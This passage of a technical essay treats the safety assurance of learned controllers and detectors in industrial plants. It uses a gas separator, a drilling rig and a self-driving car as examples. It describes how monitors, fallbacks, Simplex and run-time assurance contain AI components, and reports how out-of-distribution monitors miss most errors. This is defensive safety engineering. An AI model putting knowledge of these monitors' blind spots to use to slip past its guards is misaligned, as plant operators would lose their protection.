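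The model explains joint failures better than it predicts them, because estimating θ(x) requires many programs for the same task. Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen, in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, measured it on more than six thousand programs that people had written to one specification, but no plant owner will order that many versions of a trip. Learned components may be easier to study, since training a hundred networks costs far less than hiring a hundred programmers. The share of networks that miss a given fire estimates θ for that fire. This estimate covers only the variation that the developer introduces, so if all hundred networks learn from the same images, it does not apply to networks from a supplier who uses different ones.

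### When the difficulties differ

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that have to work in different ways, for instance with different languages or test methods. Each way of working, A or B, has its own difficulty function, and the result becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if demands that are difficult for A tend to be difficult for B too, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. If the covariance is negative, the pair does better than two independent channels would.

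Suppose the owner pairs the camera with a heat detector that misses one fire in a thousand at night and one in ten by day, when the sun warms the steel around it. If half of the fires start at night, each detector misses about 5% of all fires. Multiplying the two overall miss rates gives 0.0026 as the fraction of fires that both miss, but the model gives only 0.0001. The model still assumes that, for a given fire, one detector's miss does not make the other's more likely. Thick smoke that causes both to miss the fire would violate that assumption.

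Later work on the channels can make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in debugging, which makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. Something similar could happen to two fire detectors if their developers kept retraining both on the same missed fires.

### How far trained models fail together

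If two detectors, A and B, each miss 1% of demands and their misses are independent, both will miss the same 0.01% of demands. If B instead misses 30% of the demands that A misses, both will miss the same 0.3% of demands (0.01 × 0.3), which is 30 times as many. An owner therefore needs to measure B's miss rate on the demands that A misses, because the two separate miss rates are not enough to calculate it.

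Researchers often report a correlation coefficient instead, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 for identical ones. In this example it is about 0.29. Even when the coefficient looks low, the joint miss rate can be far higher than the product of the individual miss rates.

The available measurements on vision tasks are of this size or larger. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) compared the errors of neural networks that classify handwritten characters (EMNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR10). To allow for differences in difficulty, the researchers sorted the images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were about them. The correlation fell as uncertainty rose, but even in the most uncertain group it was 0.25 for EMNIST and 0.23 for CIFAR10. If two detectors each miss 1% of demands, a correlation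 of 0.25 would mean that both miss the same demand about 0.26% of the time.

In the Eckhardt–Lee model, the correlation should disappear among demands of equal difficulty. It did not disappear here, but a network's own uncertainty is only a rough measure of difficulty, and the images within each group still varied. The same study trained networks with a penalty for making the same errors. Reducing the correlation to about 0.5 raised their joint accuracy by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%, which is a useful gain, although the networks were still far from independent.

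In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) study the problem from the perspective of insurance, where a single cause that produces many claims at once is a familiar danger. They used real-world data to simulate three ways in which models used side by side can make errors together. The combined risk was substantial, particularly when the models shared similar algorithms, training data or a *foundation model*, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks. They expect the correlations to grow as more developers build on the same foundation models and public data sets.

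The programming experiments by Nogueira and colleagues support the same conclusion for language models. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) adds that causes outside the models can make even different foundation models fail together, such as when they rely on the same corrupted search index, faulty measurements or output from a shared tool. On the separator, two language models from rival companies might agree that the pressure is normal because both read transmitter A.

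None of these experiments involved pressure control or gas detection, so their coefficients do not apply directly to a plant's risk analysis. But they make independence a poor default assumption. An owner who wants credit for two learned detectors, A and B, should test both on the same demands and report the share of A's misses that B also misses, with separate figures for difficult conditions such as fog. If A misses 1% of demands, even 10,000 test demands will contain only about 100 misses. If B also misses 30 of these, the true share could plausibly be between about 20% and 40%.

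### Forms of diversity

A difference between two channels matters only if it removes a cause of joint failure. The table compares five ways to make two fire or gas detectors different.

| What differs | Shared cause it can remove | Shared cause that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Gaps and wrong labels in one data set | Situations missing from both data sets |
| Network architecture | Errors peculiar to one design | Gaps in the training data |
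| Sensor, of the same type | A broken or dirty instrument | Conditions that defeat this type of sensor |
| Physical principle | Conditions that defeat one principle | Errors in shared logic or in the hazard study |
| Learned against conventional method | Errors that come from training | False readings from a shared sensor; wrong requirements |

Changing only the architecture is probably the weakest choice, because both networks still learn from the same examples. Using different training data helps more if the data come from different sources rather than from one simulator.

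A second sensor of the same type protects mainly against hardware faults, but it can also help a little against software faults, because two instruments never give exactly the same reading. Littlewood and colleagues call this *data diversity* and describe an experiment that reused programs from the Knight–Leveson study. After a program failed, the experimenters gave it a slightly different input. The probability that it failed again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. Slightly different readings may therefore help when a network is wrong only at a precise pressure, but not when it is wrong about every slug.

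Using different physical principles protects against more common causes of failure. Nuclear plants commonly use protection channels that measure different quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow, so that a condition that misleads one measurement won't necessarily mislead another. The processing after the sensors also has to differ. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a 2008 accident with an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for removing spikes from the measured angle of the airflow. The algorithm had no diverse backup, although Airbus uses diverse software in its flight controls.

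Pairing a learned method with a conventional one, such as the separator's trip, removes training as a shared cause of failure. But the conventional method may still contain software. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky observe in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* that non-software alternatives, such as sensors without built-in processing, are practically disappearing for many functions. An owner who buys a simple transmitter to pair with a learned one should check what software it contains.

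Diversity can also weaken other defences. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because keeping the development teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, an important protection against wrong requirements. Airbus chose diverse software, and both companies used different processors in the redundant channels. The public record does not show which choice gave safer software for the money.

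### A complex channel and a possibly perfect one

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by pairing two very different channels. Their work grew out of the difficulty of assessing the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The primary system was required to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. It had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, and either system could shut the reactor down.

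They call the complex channel A and the simple channel B. Channel A fails on a random demand with probability p_A. Channel B may be perfect, which means that it contains no design fault that would ever cause a critical failure. The probability that it is not perfect is p_B. The argument then has three steps:

1. If B is perfect, the system works on every demand, whatever A does. It can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
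2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, namely that it fails every time A fails.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fact about B as a whole and does not depend on the current demand. Learning that B has a fault somewhere therefore does not change the probability that A fails on this demand.

The probability that the system fails is then at most p_A × p_B, with no covariance term. The third step would not hold for two complex channels, because a failure of one suggests that the demand is difficult, so the other may fail too.

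In practice, assessors know neither probability exactly, and one doubt can affect both. If A fails in testing, for example, they may wonder whether the developers of both channels misunderstood the requirements. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for everything that could defeat both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) · P_A · P_B

where P_A and P_B are now the assessors' estimates. The formula has the same form as the one for the alarm and trip, but P_B is the probability that a fault exists, not that the channel fails on a demand. With C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the system fails on at most about 2 × 10⁻⁵ of demands.

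This is a promising way to use a learned component in a safety function. Suppose the separator has a learned channel that detects a dangerous pressure rise early, alongside the simple comparison with 80 bar. If the learned channel fails on one demand in 100, the simple logic has a 1% chance of containing a design fault, and C is 10⁻⁴, the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁴. If new wells produced slugs that the learned channel never recognised, P_A would rise to 1, but the bound would rise only to about 0.01, because the simple channel's chance of containing a design fault does not depend on the mix of demands.

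Littlewood and Rushby's calculation covers only design faults, leaving out hardware failures for simplicity. On the separator, hardware failures would dominate. If both channels close the same inlet valve and that valve fails on 0.004 of demands, the function's PFD is at least 0.004, however good the logic is. A second channel can also cause needless shutdowns, which the owner has to weigh against the added protection.

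P_B is the hardest number to justify. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience in assessing it, and choose a deliberately cautious value of 10⁻². Evidence could include a formal proof that the logic meets its specification, and a single failure in final testing would invalidate the claimed value. B could pass such scrutiny if it only compares one reading with one limit, but a neural network in that role could hardly do so.

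A 1% chance of imperfection means that the simple channel is probably perfect, but has a 1% chance of containing a fault. If it does contain one, the bound allows for the pair being no better than the learned channel alone. A PFD of 1% would instead mean that the channel fails on one demand in 100. If a supplier sells the same logic to a hundred plants, either all of them have the fault or none does.

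Perfection is also a strict standard, because even a tiny fault on a demand that will practically never occur would violate it. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax it to "quasi-perfect", a failure probability so small that it amounts to perfection in practice.

Another difficulty is that C has to account for every link between the assessors' doubts about A and about B. Littlewood and Rushby describe an alternative by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo that does not need this assumption. If assessors are 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, they can be at least 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than 10⁻⁸ of demands, because the two doubts, 5% and 10%, add up to 15%. But the result does not limit how often the system could fail in the remaining 15% of cases,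 so it gives no average failure probability to use in a risk calculation.

Wrong requirements are the most serious threat, because a channel can meet them perfectly and still fail. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the system used the one it rated healthier, but that computer could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level and could generate a warning, but the flight warning computer ignored it unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to the same mistaken idea of how to judge a computer's health, and regard the incident as essentially a common-cause failure.

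British nuclear guidance recommends claiming a probability of no less than 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults. At that limit, reducing both P_A and P_B to 10⁻⁴ would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸ but leave the system's bound at 10⁻⁵. The owner would then gain more from checking the hazard study and the requirements than from improving either channel.

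## Containing a learned controller with monitors and fallbacks

Even if nobody can prove that the separator's learned controller always moves the outlet valve correctly, conventional equipment around it can limit the effects of its mistakes. The trip already does this, but each trip stops production and counts as a demand in the risk calculation. The owner can add a layer between the controller and the trip that corrects most mistakes before the pressure reaches 80 bar. This layer has four parts:

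- *Output limits* check every command before it reaches the valve. For example, ordinary code could keep the outlet valve at least 30% open whenever the pressure is above 73 bar.
- A *state monitor* compares the pressure with a threshold below the trip point, whatever command the controller has just sent.
- A *switch* determines which controller's commands reach the valves.
- A *fallback controller* brings the pressure down by simple rules, though less efficiently than the learned controller would on a good day.

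Suppose a slug of liquid arrives and the network starts to close the outlet valve. Once the pressure passes 73 bar, the output limits hold the valve at 30% open. If the pressure keeps rising, the monitor detects it, the switch disconnects the network, and the fallback controller opens the outlet valve and cuts the inflow. Output limits alone would not be enough, because whether a valve position is safe depends on the inflow.

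The monitor can use the higher of the readings from transmitter A, which serves the controller, and transmitter B, which serves the trip, so that it doesn't depend on only one. A false low reading from one transmitter then does no harm as long as the other works, but a false high reading from either causes an unnecessary switch to the fallback. Like the trip, the monitor needs hardware separate from the control computer.

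### Simplex and runtime assurance

The idea predates the current interest in AI. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) traces it to the *Simplex* architecture, which Lui Sha, a co-author of the paper, set out in a 2001 article. Simplex pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify. When a monitor detects that the system is approaching an unsafe region, control switches to the backup. The safety argument then depends on the monitor, the switch and the backup, so developers can make the main controller as complex as they like.

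The switch to the backup must happen while the backup can still keep the system safe. Bansal and colleagues express this as a set of safe states in which the system starts, and from each of which the backup has an action that leads to another state in the set. A separator with a limit of 80 bar is already outside such a set at 79 bar if its pressure is rising so fast that no available action can keep it below the limit.

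ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) sets requirements for using the same idea in aviation, mainly in unmanned aircraft, and calls it *run-time assurance*. ASTM, a standards organisation, lists this edition as active. It covers any "complex function", including a neural network, that has not gone through accepted aviation design assurance. The parts around that function must have that assurance, at a level determined by the aircraft's safety assessment.

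ASTM distinguishes two limits. The system must never cross the *predefined bounds*; if it does, the run-time assurance has failed. The *trigger threshold* lies inside these bounds, and the monitor activates a recovery function when the system reaches it. The recovery region lies between the two limits, where the aircraft is still safe but the complex function no longer has control.

One of ASTM's examples, which involves no AI, is a system on US Air Force F-16 fighters that takes control when a crash into the ground is imminent, flies a recovery manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot is the complex function in this example, because a pilot can occasionally be disoriented or unconscious. The method requires a reliable way to detect that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, but not an explanation of why the pilot failed.

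Under ASTM's rules, designers must use run-time assurance only where a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it. They should also not use it to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

### The pattern in TR 5469

TR 5469 includes in its scope the use of non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls. It also describes ways to contain AI inside a safety function. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, adapted its architecture to a safety instrumented system. The signal passes through these steps:

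1. The trained AI function produces its outputs, which go to a voting step.
2. Limiting logic, where it is possible, restricts the result to an allowed range.
3. A supervisory component compares the outputs with a safe domain. It can tighten the restrictions or force a switch.
4. After a switch, a backup decision system takes over. It can be a person or a conventional system, and it does little more than bring the process to a safe state.

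The ASTM and TR 5469 patterns differ mainly in their names and in what they emphasise:

| Task | ASTM | TR 5469 | On the separator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the input data | Input manager | No separate part | Comparison of transmitters A and B |
| Combine several outputs | No separate part | Voting | Not used |
| Restrict commands | Part of the safety monitor's task | Limiting logic | Minimum opening of the outlet valve |
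| Detect danger | Safety monitor | Supervisory component | Pressure threshold |
| Change controller | Switch | Switch | Switch |
| Take over | Recovery function | Backup decision system | Conventional controller |

Voting between networks adds little if they were trained similarly. The supervisory component needs more care. The pattern allows it to be a person, conventional software or another AI, and an AI trained on the controller's simulator would probably misjudge the same slugs as the controller.

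Myklebust and colleagues propose a variant that separates monitoring from supervision. One component monitors the AI's inputs, outputs and performance and reports to the supervisor, who should be a human. Another retrains the model offline when its performance declines. A human supervisor suits slow decisions, such as taking a deteriorating controller out of service. On the separator, ordinary code has to make the decision to switch, because it must be made within about a second.

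### Placing the switching threshold

The threshold has to leave enough room for the pressure to rise while the layer responds:

threshold = limit − rate of rise × response time − margin

If the outlet valve closes completely, the pressure rises by 0.5 bar a second. The fallback controller stops the rise by closing a fast control valve on the inlet, separate from the trip's shutdown valve. The transmitter takes one second to respond, the monitor takes another to confirm the reading, and the valve takes four to close, so the pressure rises by 3 bar before the inlet is shut. The monitor's threshold must therefore be no higher than 77 bar to keep the pressure from passing the 80 bar trip point.

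A threshold of exactly 77 bar leaves no margin for error. If the transmitters can read 0.5 bar too low and the valve can take a second longer than planned, the threshold should be 76 bar. ASTM requires designers to count every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. Counting only the monitor's computing time would put the threshold far too high.

The result depends heavily on how fast the pressure rises. Without a margin, the latest possible thresholds are:

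| Rate of rise | Rise in six seconds | Latest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 bar a minute | 0.05 bar | 79.95 bar |
| 0.5 bar a second | 3 bar | 77 bar |
| 1 bar a second | 6 bar | 74 bar |
| 2 bar a second | 12 bar | 68 bar |

The last threshold is below the normal operating pressure of 70 bar, so the layer cannot prevent a trip in that case. Starting from 70 bar, the layer can handle a rise of at most 10 bar in six seconds, or about 1.7 bar a second. If the pressure rises faster, the plant has to rely on the trip and the relief valve.

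A fixed threshold of 74 bar would cover rises of up to 1 bar a second, but ordinary pressure swings might reach it every day. The monitor could instead estimate the rate of rise, r, from recent readings and act when the pressure plus 6 × r reaches 80 bar, which would leave slow rises to the learned controller for longer while still catching fast ones early. ASTM allows such moving thresholds but warns that they can be imprecise and may need an extra margin. On the separator, an error of 0.2 bar a second in the estimated rate shifts the threshold by 1.2 bar.

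The designers also need a rule for switching back. If the learned controller regained control as soon as the pressure fell below 76 bar, it might repeat its mistake within seconds, and control would alternate between it and the fallback. ASTM calls this *chattering* and advises designers to prevent it. On the separator, the learned controller might have to wait until the pressure has stayed below 72 bar for ten minutes. If the fallback takes over twice in one day, an engineer should find out why before anyone reconnects the learned controller.

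### When there is no safe state

The separator's fallback can cut the inflow and let the pressure drop. A drilling rig that holds its position with thrusters cannot fall back on stopping them, because it would drift. ASTM covers both cases by distinguishing recovery functions that "fail safe" from those that "fail functional". The rig's fallback has to keep controlling position, so it must be a complete second position controller.

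The threshold calculation still works, with distance in place of pressure. Suppose the rig will damage the pipe to the well if it moves more than 20 metres from its target position. A wrong thrust command moves it at half a metre a second, and the fallback needs 16 seconds to detect the drift and stop it. The rig covers 8 metres in that time, so the switch to the fallback has to happen within 12 metres of the target position.

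In a storm the rig might drift at one metre a second, and the fallback might need 24 seconds to stop it. The rig would then move 24 metres, so no threshold could prevent damage. The crew would have to stop drilling and disconnect from the well before the weather became that bad, however well the learned controller was performing. The simple fallback controller therefore limits the conditions in which the learned controller may be used. This weakens the case for installing a learned controller, because it would probably be most useful in difficult weather.

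A fallback that has to keep working also needs more preparation than one that only closes a valve. It needs up-to-date estimates of wind and current, so it has to run continuously in the background. ASTM requires its output to be available when it is selected, and requires designers to prevent harmful jolts when control changes. If there are several fallbacks, the monitor needs a fixed order of priority. On the rig, the order might be the conventional controller, then manual control if the crew can take over in time, and then disconnection.

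Needless switches also do more harm. On the separator, they temporarily reduce production. On the rig, each one replaces a working controller with one that may be worse at holding position.

### What the safety layer may take from the learned layer

In a traditional Simplex design, the safety layer uses none of the learned layer's results. This protects it from the learned layer's errors but can make it very cautious. Bansal and colleagues investigated when designers can relax this rule, using a self-driving car as an example.

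The car's learned layer detects obstacles, finds the lanes and drives. The safety layer detects obstacles with a conventional algorithm that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The algorithm is guaranteed to find any obstacle at distance x that is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This guarantee gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the learned layer misses such an obstacle, the safety layer brakes.

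In an earlier version, Perception Simplex, the safety layer had no lane information, so it could bring the car to a complete stop for an obstacle beside its path. In Synergistic Simplex, the safety layer uses the learned layer's lane detection. The safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores the rest.

#### The independence condition

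The safety layer may borrow a learned function only if that function and the one it guards are independent, in the sense that neither uses the other's output, directly or through other functions. Bansal and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- Lane detection is admissible because it neither feeds the obstacle detector nor depends on it.
- A function that feeds the obstacle detector, such as image preprocessing, is not admissible. A fault in it could disable both the detector and its guard.
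- A function that uses the obstacle detector's output, such as a planner, is excluded too. The link would create a loop, which the analysis does not cover.

The paper's main theorem concerns the case where the learned obstacle detector fails but lane detection is correct. The probability that the fault reaches the car's control is then zero, as in Perception Simplex, because the new link can only pass on faults from lane detection. If lane detection is correct, the safety layer still works and catches the missed obstacle.

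If both learned functions fail, the new link makes things worse. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault reaches the control directly, f₂ the same for an obstacle fault, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault corrupts the safety layer. The probability that the control goes wrong is then

- f₁ with Perception Simplex
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no safety layer

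If all three probabilities are 0.5, the results are 0.5, 0.625 and 0.75. In this case, borrowing the lane information halves the safety layer's benefit.

The rate at which both functions fail together therefore matters a great deal, but the independence condition does not limit it. The condition concerns the flow of information between functions, so two functions that exchange nothing can still fail on the same foggy road. Both also use the same sensors, and in the experiments both belonged to a single end-to-end driving model. Bansal and colleagues reply that a car that misjudges its lane is unsafe with or without the new link. This is a fair defence for cars, but in a plant the borrowed information may have no other safety role, in which case the link would create a new hazard.

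On the separator, a learned estimate of whether a slug is arriving might help the monitor avoid needless switches. The condition rules out using this estimate in the monitor if the learned controller also uses it to choose its valve position, because one wrong estimate could make the controller close the valve and cause the monitor to classify the rise in pressure as harmless.

#### Constraints in the other direction

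Information can also flow from the safety layer to the learned layer. When the learned layer proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends back the constraints that the action violates, and the learned layer proposes another. If the new action passes the check, the car carries it out. Otherwise the safety layer uses its own safe action. Another theorem shows that the chosen action always meets the constraints if the check never approves an unsafe action and a safe action is always available. This link is easier to accept because the learned layer can propose actions but cannot override the check.

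#### Experiments

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane link in the CARLA driving simulator, running each configuration ten times. They deliberately made the learned layer miss an obstacle. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the learned layer alone crashed in every run, while both designs with a safety layer stopped in time. With the obstacle beside the lane, no configuration crashed, but Perception Simplex completed the route in only one of ten runs, compared with seven for Synergistic Simplex.

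A separate test of the constraint link used another simulator, where the car completed the route in 29 of 39 runs. No test covered both links together. The tests also assumed static obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection, and the CARLA runs used clear daylight. Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. The safety claim therefore depends on the proof and its assumptions, while the experiments mainly show that the car makes fewer unnecessary stops.

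### Monitors of inputs and confidence

A state monitor responds to what is happening to the process. Other monitors observe the model itself and are designed to predict whether its output will be wrong. These can give an earlier warning, and they are sometimes the only option because a camera system often has no simple independent measurement to reveal its errors.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three types:

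- An *operational design domain monitor* checks whether conditions are within the range that the engineers specified. On the separator, it could check the inflow and temperature against fixed limits.
- An *out-of-distribution monitor* checks whether an input differs substantially from the training data.
- An *out-of-model-scope monitor* tries to detect inputs on which this particular model will fail, whether or not they resemble the training data.

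The difference between the last two is easy to miss, because researchers often use the same techniques for both. An unfamiliar input and a wrong output are separate things, as four cases on the separator show:

| | Correct valve movement | Wrong valve movement |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Normal operation | A rare pattern was in the training data, but the network never learned it |
| Unfamiliar input | A new well produces unusual flow, but the network handles it | The first large slug arrives and the network closes the valve |

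An out-of-distribution monitor catches only the error in the bottom row. It misses the familiar input with the wrong output and raises a false alarm for the new well. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a similar example of a familiar input with a wrong output. Developers chose the training settings with the best overall score, but the resulting model had failed to learn one traffic sign.

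Dario and colleagues note that neural networks are often overconfident when they are wrong, so the model's own confidence does not solve the problem either.

#### How many errors these monitors catch

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) measured how much such monitors help a detector that looks for people in photographs. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in the test images. The researchers then let each monitor reject images it rated as unsafe, with a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, and counted how many people the detector found in the remaining images.

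Three standard out-of-distribution monitors raised the figure to only 65.1–65.5%. Rejecting images at random would have left it at about 64.3%, so these monitors were barely better than chance. The measure does not directly give the share of errors that each monitor caught, but if a monitor had caught many of them, far fewer missed people would have remained.

The researchers' own monitor did much better, with 84.5%. They trained it on images labelled by whether the detector had missed someone, so it learned to predict failure instead of novelty. It compares the detector's internal representation of an image with that of a large general vision model, and treats a mismatch as a warning. The detector still missed about one in six people in the images the monitor accepted.

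The new monitor's advantage shrank on unfamiliar images. Across six sets of them, including cartoons, paintings and bad weather, it averaged 34.2%, and the best of the three standard monitors averaged 32.8%. On sketches, two of the standard monitors beat it. Training on known failures seems to help most with failures of the same kind.

These results come from photographs of people, so the percentages do not carry over to pressure control. False alarms are a more general problem. A controller that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 a day, and a monitor that wrongly rejected 5% of them would interrupt it more than 4,000 times a day. The plant would need a far lower false alarm rate, but lowering it with the same monitor would mean catching fewer errors.

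An input monitor can still be useful on the separator. If it recognises an incoming slug before the pressure starts to rise, the fallback controller can respond sooner to the fast rises that the pressure monitor is too slow to handle. The owner should treat the input monitor as a supplement and keep the pressure monitor, which works whether or not anyone foresaw the cause.

### How much credit the layer earns

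Suppose the learned controller makes one dangerous error a year, meaning one that would drive the pressure to the trip point if nothing intervened. A monitor and fallback that correct 95% of these errors would reduce the rate to 0.05 a year, or one in 20 years. But if the monitor and fallback are part of the ordinary control system, the risk calculation must still use 0.1 a year, the lowest rate allowed for a system without a SIL.

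To claim a failure probability of 0.05, which is within SIL 1, the owner needs a layer that is independent of the learned controller and that the supplier has developed as a safety function. The corresponding 95% success rate has to cover the whole chain from the transmitter to the valve. If the monitor detects 95% of the errors but the fallback and its valve work only 97% of the time, the layer corrects about 92%, and 0.08 errors a year get through.

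The errors that get through are also not a random sample. The monitor is most likely to fail on fast pressure rises, which also leave the operator no time to respond to the alarm. Assume that all the remaining errors are of this kind. With no credit for the alarm, a trip that fails on 0.005 of demands and a relief valve that fails on 0.01, the vessel's failure frequency is

0.05 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

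This is 2.5 times the tolerable frequency, although giving the alarm its usual credit would have reduced the calculated frequency to a quarter of the tolerable one.

### The case for trusting the guards

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue for relying on other parts of the system rather than on making the learned controller more reliable. Critical systems may need to fail less than once in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot demonstrate such a rate, so assessors also need a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. They cannot get this for a learned component because its workings are opaque.

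Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want several layers of simpler systems to guard the AI, some of which engineers can build and check by conventional methods. The safety case then needs only weak assumptions about the AI. They contrast this *dependability perspective* with a *trustworthiness perspective*, which relies on careful training, testing and internal safeguards to make the AI itself safe. In practice, approaches range between the two, depending on how much the safety case relies on the AI. Engineers have long used similar methods to include commercial software of uncertain quality in critical systems.

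The argument is convincing for the separator, whose guards need only a pressure reading. But the weak assumptions still include an error rate, because a monitor that catches 95% of errors is adequate if the controller makes one error a year, but far from adequate if it makes one a day.

The approach is harder to apply when the guard has to perceive its surroundings. A guard that checks whether a self-driving car is about to hit another vehicle must first detect that vehicle, which may itself require machine learning. The separator's fire camera has the same problem, because a guard against missed fires needs its own way to recognise a fire. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both perspectives are necessary in such cases. They suggest backing up learned guards with layers of simpler or different guards, the last of which is conventional.

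That last layer may provide only part of the protection needed. The lidar algorithm in Synergistic Simplex shows that conventional perception is sometimes possible, but it detects only that an obstacle exists, and its guarantee does not cover obstacles that move towards the car. For the fire camera, a heat detector could be the last layer, but it might react only once the fire had grown. The owner would then have to rely on the camera in the early minutes of a fire, and would still need evidence about the camera itself, whatever guards were added.

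### A learned controller on a distillation column

The best-documented example from a process plant is a distillation column at a Japanese chemical works where ENEOS Materials produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The automation company Yokogawa supplied the controller, which was trained with reinforcement learning. Nearly all the public information comes from these two companies.

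According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the existing control system could not regulate two of the column's valves well enough, so operators adjusted them by hand. The companies first trained the AI on a simulator, then let it propose valve settings, which operators entered themselves. They let it control the valves directly only after that.

The direct test ran for 35 days in early 2022. After a maintenance shutdown, the AI controlled the column for most of another year. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that the plant had formally adopted it. The company claims that the adoption was a world first, that the AI kept the liquid level stable through summer and winter, and that it used 40% less steam than manual control.

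The containment is conventional. Plant staff told Yokogawa that they had not been worried, because the plant has safety instrumentation and they can stop the AI and return to normal operation. During the 35 days, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they should stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. This shows that a learned controller is hard to judge by its commands, because an unusual valve movement may be a mistake or an improvement. A liquid level outside its limits is a problem in either case.

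Returning to normal operation presumably means that an operator adjusts the valves by hand, since the older system could not control them. Operators who seldom do this may lose the skill, a problem Yokogawa does not discuss. The company's two accounts also include no figures for how often anyone stopped the AI or how often a safety function had to act. A year of stable operation is encouraging, but a risk calculation would need those figures.

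Yokogawa has since installed the same type of controller at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several AI agents control acid gas removal. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes a similar sequence, in which Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated them and then connected them to its existing control system so that the plant's safety functions would still apply. *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant* (Cook, 2025) reports savings of 10 to 15% in steam and in amine, the chemical that absorbs the acid gases. A detailed evaluation was still under way when Yokogawa announced the project in October 2025.

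## Relying on an operator to detect and intervene

The separator's alarm at 75 bar works as a barrier only if an operator notices it, works out what to do and cuts the inflow before the trip acts at 80 bar. The risk calculation is based on the operator succeeding nine times in ten, so the owner needs requirements for the operator's response as well as for the trip.

*Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, a trade article, gives credit for such a response only under four conditions. The person who responds must not be the one who caused the event. The action must be complete within the process safety time. The operator needs a clear alarm, written steps and training, and the company needs evidence that operators can detect the problem and act in time. For a separator with a learned controller, this becomes:

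- The alarm has its own transmitter and its own path to the control room, so a fault in the controller cannot silence it.
- The operator has time to finish before the trip acts.
- The procedure names one action, which is to cut the inflow at the wells.
- Every operator has practised that action. Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA and Human Factors*, a paper from a US consultancy, calls for a repeat demonstration at least once a year, including proof that the response is fast enough.
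- The commands to the well valves do not pass through the control computer.

A hazard review by Process Improvement Institute (2026) illustrates the conditions on both the signal and the time to respond. At a plant that pumps liquid from storage spheres to a vaporiser, an operator who relies on the level reading may fail to switch away from a nearly empty sphere. The reviewers gave no credit for the existing low-level alarm because it was part of the cause. They accepted an alarm from the safety system's own level transmitter, which gives the operator more than 60 minutes to switch spheres.

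### From ten minutes to four

The operator's response has four steps. The times below are illustrative.

| Step | What the operator does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notices the alarm among other signals and confirms that the pressure is rising | 1 minute |
| Diagnosis | Works out why: a slug, a stuck outlet valve or too much gas from a well | 3 minutes |
| Decision | Chooses to cut the inflow and accepts the lost production | 1 minute |
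| Action | Sends the commands and waits for the well valves to close | 1 minute |

When the pressure rises by half a bar a minute, this response takes six of the ten minutes before the trip and stops the rise at 78 bar.

Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, also give a guideline of ten minutes, which they derive from EEMUA 191, an alarm standard that allows six high-priority alarms an hour. Their minimum for exceptional cases is two minutes, the time the pilots of US Airways Flight 1549 took to decide what to do after a bird strike caused the loss of all engine power. Those pilots had long experience and an excellent cockpit layout. The ten-minute figure comes from a limit on workload and the two-minute figure from a single emergency, so neither is a measured response time for plant operators.

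Suppose the outlet valve starts to stick. With the conventional controller, the valve soon stops slightly short of the required position. Slightly more gas enters than leaves, so the pressure rises by half a bar a minute and the operator has the full ten minutes.

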